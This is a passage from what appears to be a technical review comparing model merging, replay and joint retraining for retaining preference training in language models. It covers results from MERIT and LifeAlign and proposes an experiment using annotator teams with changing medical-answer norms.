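Merging beat joint training in the experiments in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026), even though all the data were available from the start. Their method, MERIT, first measures each dataset's gradient at the starting model, using up to 200 examples. It finds the main directions in which these gradients conflict and splits the datasets into groups along them. It then trains one copy of the model on each group and averages the copies, weighting each by its number of training tokens.

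They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, on 136 tasks. MERIT and joint training used the same number of tokens:

| Test | Original model | Joint training | MERIT, eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions about images | 53.2 | 41.9 | 52.0 |
| Reading text in images | 61.2 | 68.0 | 75.2 |
| Mean of six other tests | 52.5 | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| Mean of all eight | 53.7 | 54.3 | 57.0 |

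Splitting the datasets into eight groups at random gave a mean of only 54.5, so the choice of groups produced most of the gain.

The merged model did better on these tests even though it fitted the training data less well. In a version with four groups, the training loss after one epoch was 1.17 for the merged model and 0.56 for the jointly trained one. The merged model's weights had moved 7.5 from their starting values, compared with 19.7 for the jointly trained model. Choi and Kim argue that staying close to the starting weights acts as regularisation, which helps a model on unfamiliar data.

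The MERIT paper also proves that, when the loss is bowl-shaped, the merged model's loss is no higher than the average of the separate models' losses. The proof does not compare merging with joint training, so only the experiments support choosing MERIT over joint training.

The test of open-ended questions is the most relevant to retention. Joint training on the new tasks taught the model to give short answers, which damaged its earlier conversational ability, while the merged model kept nearly all of it. The same happened with a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, whose score on this test fell from 67.1 to 50.2 after joint training but only to 66.2 with MERIT. MERIT scored higher overall, 61.5 to 60.9, only because of this test. On the other seven tests, joint training led by 62.4 to 60.8, so staying close to the original model also meant learning less.

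MERIT also doesn't save compute. Training took about 24% longer than joint training for the smaller model and 0.8% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the initial gradient measurements add to that. Its practical advantage is that the groups can train on separate machines that don't communicate.

Choi and Kim's joint training did not reuse the data that gave the original model its conversational ability, whereas joint retraining in the running case would include the cautious pairs. The experiment therefore shows that merging can protect behaviour that the training mixture neglects, but not that merging retains a preference better than training on that preference again.

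### LifeAlign: six preference tasks in sequence

LifeAlign, a method from Li and colleagues, is more relevant to the question because it learns a sequence of preference datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn: general instructions, a comparison of human and ChatGPT answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, a second safety dataset, and factual questions that invite common misconceptions. At each stage, they used supervised fine-tuning and then preference training.

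LifeAlign mixes stored pairs from earlier tasks into the preference training and multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − σ(r))², where r is DPO's scaled gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This factor is 0.25 when the model has no preference (r = 0) and 0.014 when r = 2, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little effect on training.

After each task, LifeAlign consolidates the update to the adapter. It first discards the weakest components of the update, keeping 90% of its squared size. It then splits the rest into a part Δ∥ that lies in the directions of earlier updates and a part Δ⊥ perpendicular to them, and adds

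$$\Delta_{\text{kept}} = \Delta_\perp + \tfrac12\,\Delta_\parallel$$

to the model's weights. This amounts to a merge in which λ is ½ in the directions that earlier tasks used and 1 in all others. New learning that doesn't overlap with the old keeps its full strength, which a single λ cannot achieve.

A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, judged the answers. Negative backward transfer means forgetting:

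| Method | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign without consolidation | 51.8 | −4.5 |
| LifeAlign without the new loss | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Joint training | 57.0 | – |

With both the new loss and consolidation removed, LifeAlign scored 49.1, the same as ordinary replay. Consolidation alone therefore seems to have added 6.5 points to replay. The full method matched joint training, and its advantage over replay was 8.3 points with Qwen, 3.5 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 with Mistral 7B.

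This is good evidence that controlling how an update changes the weights can protect earlier preference training. It does not show that merging can replace old data, because LifeAlign uses both merging and old data, and Li and colleagues leave a version without stored pairs to future work. The scores measure the quality of written answers, not agreement with held-out preference pairs. The six datasets cover different subjects and aims, and none records a norm changing over time.

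If a norm does change, the consolidation rule could limit how far the model adapts. Suppose the direct update contains −0.8 times the cautious task vector, along with other changes. LifeAlign would add only −0.4 times that vector. This protects caution about chest pain from accidental loss, but it also weakens the correction that the direct annotators wanted for colds.

### When to merge and when to retrain

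It is unknown whether merging ever retains an earlier human preference better than joint retraining. No published experiment appears to have merged reward models or policies trained on successive human preference datasets and compared the result with joint retraining. *TPMM-DPO* merges policies from successive rounds, but its later preferences came from a fixed reward model, and the paper does not compare the method with joint retraining. Bhandari and colleagues trained on successive preference objectives but did not test merging, replay or joint retraining.

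The evidence from other tasks best supports merging when the developer has lost the old data but still has the old model. The two models should be close together, with no loss barrier between them on old or new preference pairs. The new data should contain few or no examples of the old norm, rather than examples that contradict it. Merging also makes more sense when the developer can accept a somewhat weaker new preference.

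If the developer still has the old preference pairs and can afford a training run, replay or joint retraining is the safer default. Merging is a poor choice when the new preference must take full effect everywhere, or when sequential fine-tuning has not damaged the old preference. When informed annotators have reversed a norm, retraining lets the developer remove or relabel the disputed pairs, which merging cannot do.

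The developer can also train after merging. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) tested whether DPO works better before or after a merge. DPO on the merged model reduced harmful answers by 6.5%, compared with 3.1% when each model had DPO first. However, general performance rose by 3% with DPO after the merge and 7% with DPO before it. If the developer still has some cautious pairs, it could include them in training after the merge.

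### The missing experiment

A direct test would need two teams of annotators working from different guidelines. The first team would label medical answers for caution and the second for directness, and the training data would arrive in that order. Both teams would also label every held-out pair, with several annotators from each team so that noise doesn't pass for a change in norms. The researchers would divide these pairs into four groups:

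| What happened to the norm | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams taught it | Facts must be correct | Accuracy |
| Only the second team taught it | Name the usual dose | Learning of the new norm |
| The second team never labelled it | Urgency about chest pain | Retention |
| The second team reversed it | Sending people with colds to a doctor | Share of pairs won by each team |

The third group is the most important. The second team's labels on these held-out pairs would show whether that team still agrees with the old norm, and so whether losing the norm was a mistake. In the fourth group, low agreement with the first team would be a success if the developer wanted the change. With 1,000 pairs in each group, each accuracy estimate would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

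The experiment would compare sequential fine-tuning at several learning rates, replay at several shares of old data, joint retraining, a single merge after training, and averaging during training. The merges should include a direct model trained from the cautious one and another trained from the SFT model. Each method would get the same number of training steps in the second round. Joint retraining, which starts again from the SFT model, should also have a second run with enough steps to cover both datasets fully. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of continued pre-training, similarly compares merging with several replay shares and gives its main replay runs the same token budget as training without replay.

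Merging and replay must also have equal access to old data. If merging uses 400 cautious pairs to choose λ, replay should train on the same 400 pairs. A separate comparison should allow no old pairs, with λ fixed in advance and sequential fine-tuning as the only baseline.

The researchers can also shift each method's balance between old and new preferences by changing λ, the learning rate or the replay share. They should therefore compare how well each method keeps the old preferences at the same accuracy on the second team's pairs. Merging would beat replay if it kept more of the urgency about chest pain at that accuracy.

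Group averages could still hide changes. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a helpful model on harmlessness, the largest losses were on the pairs where it had most strongly favoured the helpful answer. With instruction following and honesty, the pairs with the strongest preferences gained the most. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since pairs selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when tested again. Training a second model on the original data with a different random seed would show how large this effect is.

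The researchers should run the experiment on both reward models and policies, in both orders and with several random seeds. For policies, annotators from both teams should also judge newly written answers. The researchers should continue the sequence for at least five rounds, since some merging schedules fail only in later rounds.

A smaller version could start with the eight sequences that Bhandari and colleagues already built. Merging their checkpoints would take no further training, and replay or joint retraining would need only a few hundred steps per run. Those sequences would test norms that later training neglects, but testing reversed norms would require new labels from people who had deliberately changed their guidelines.
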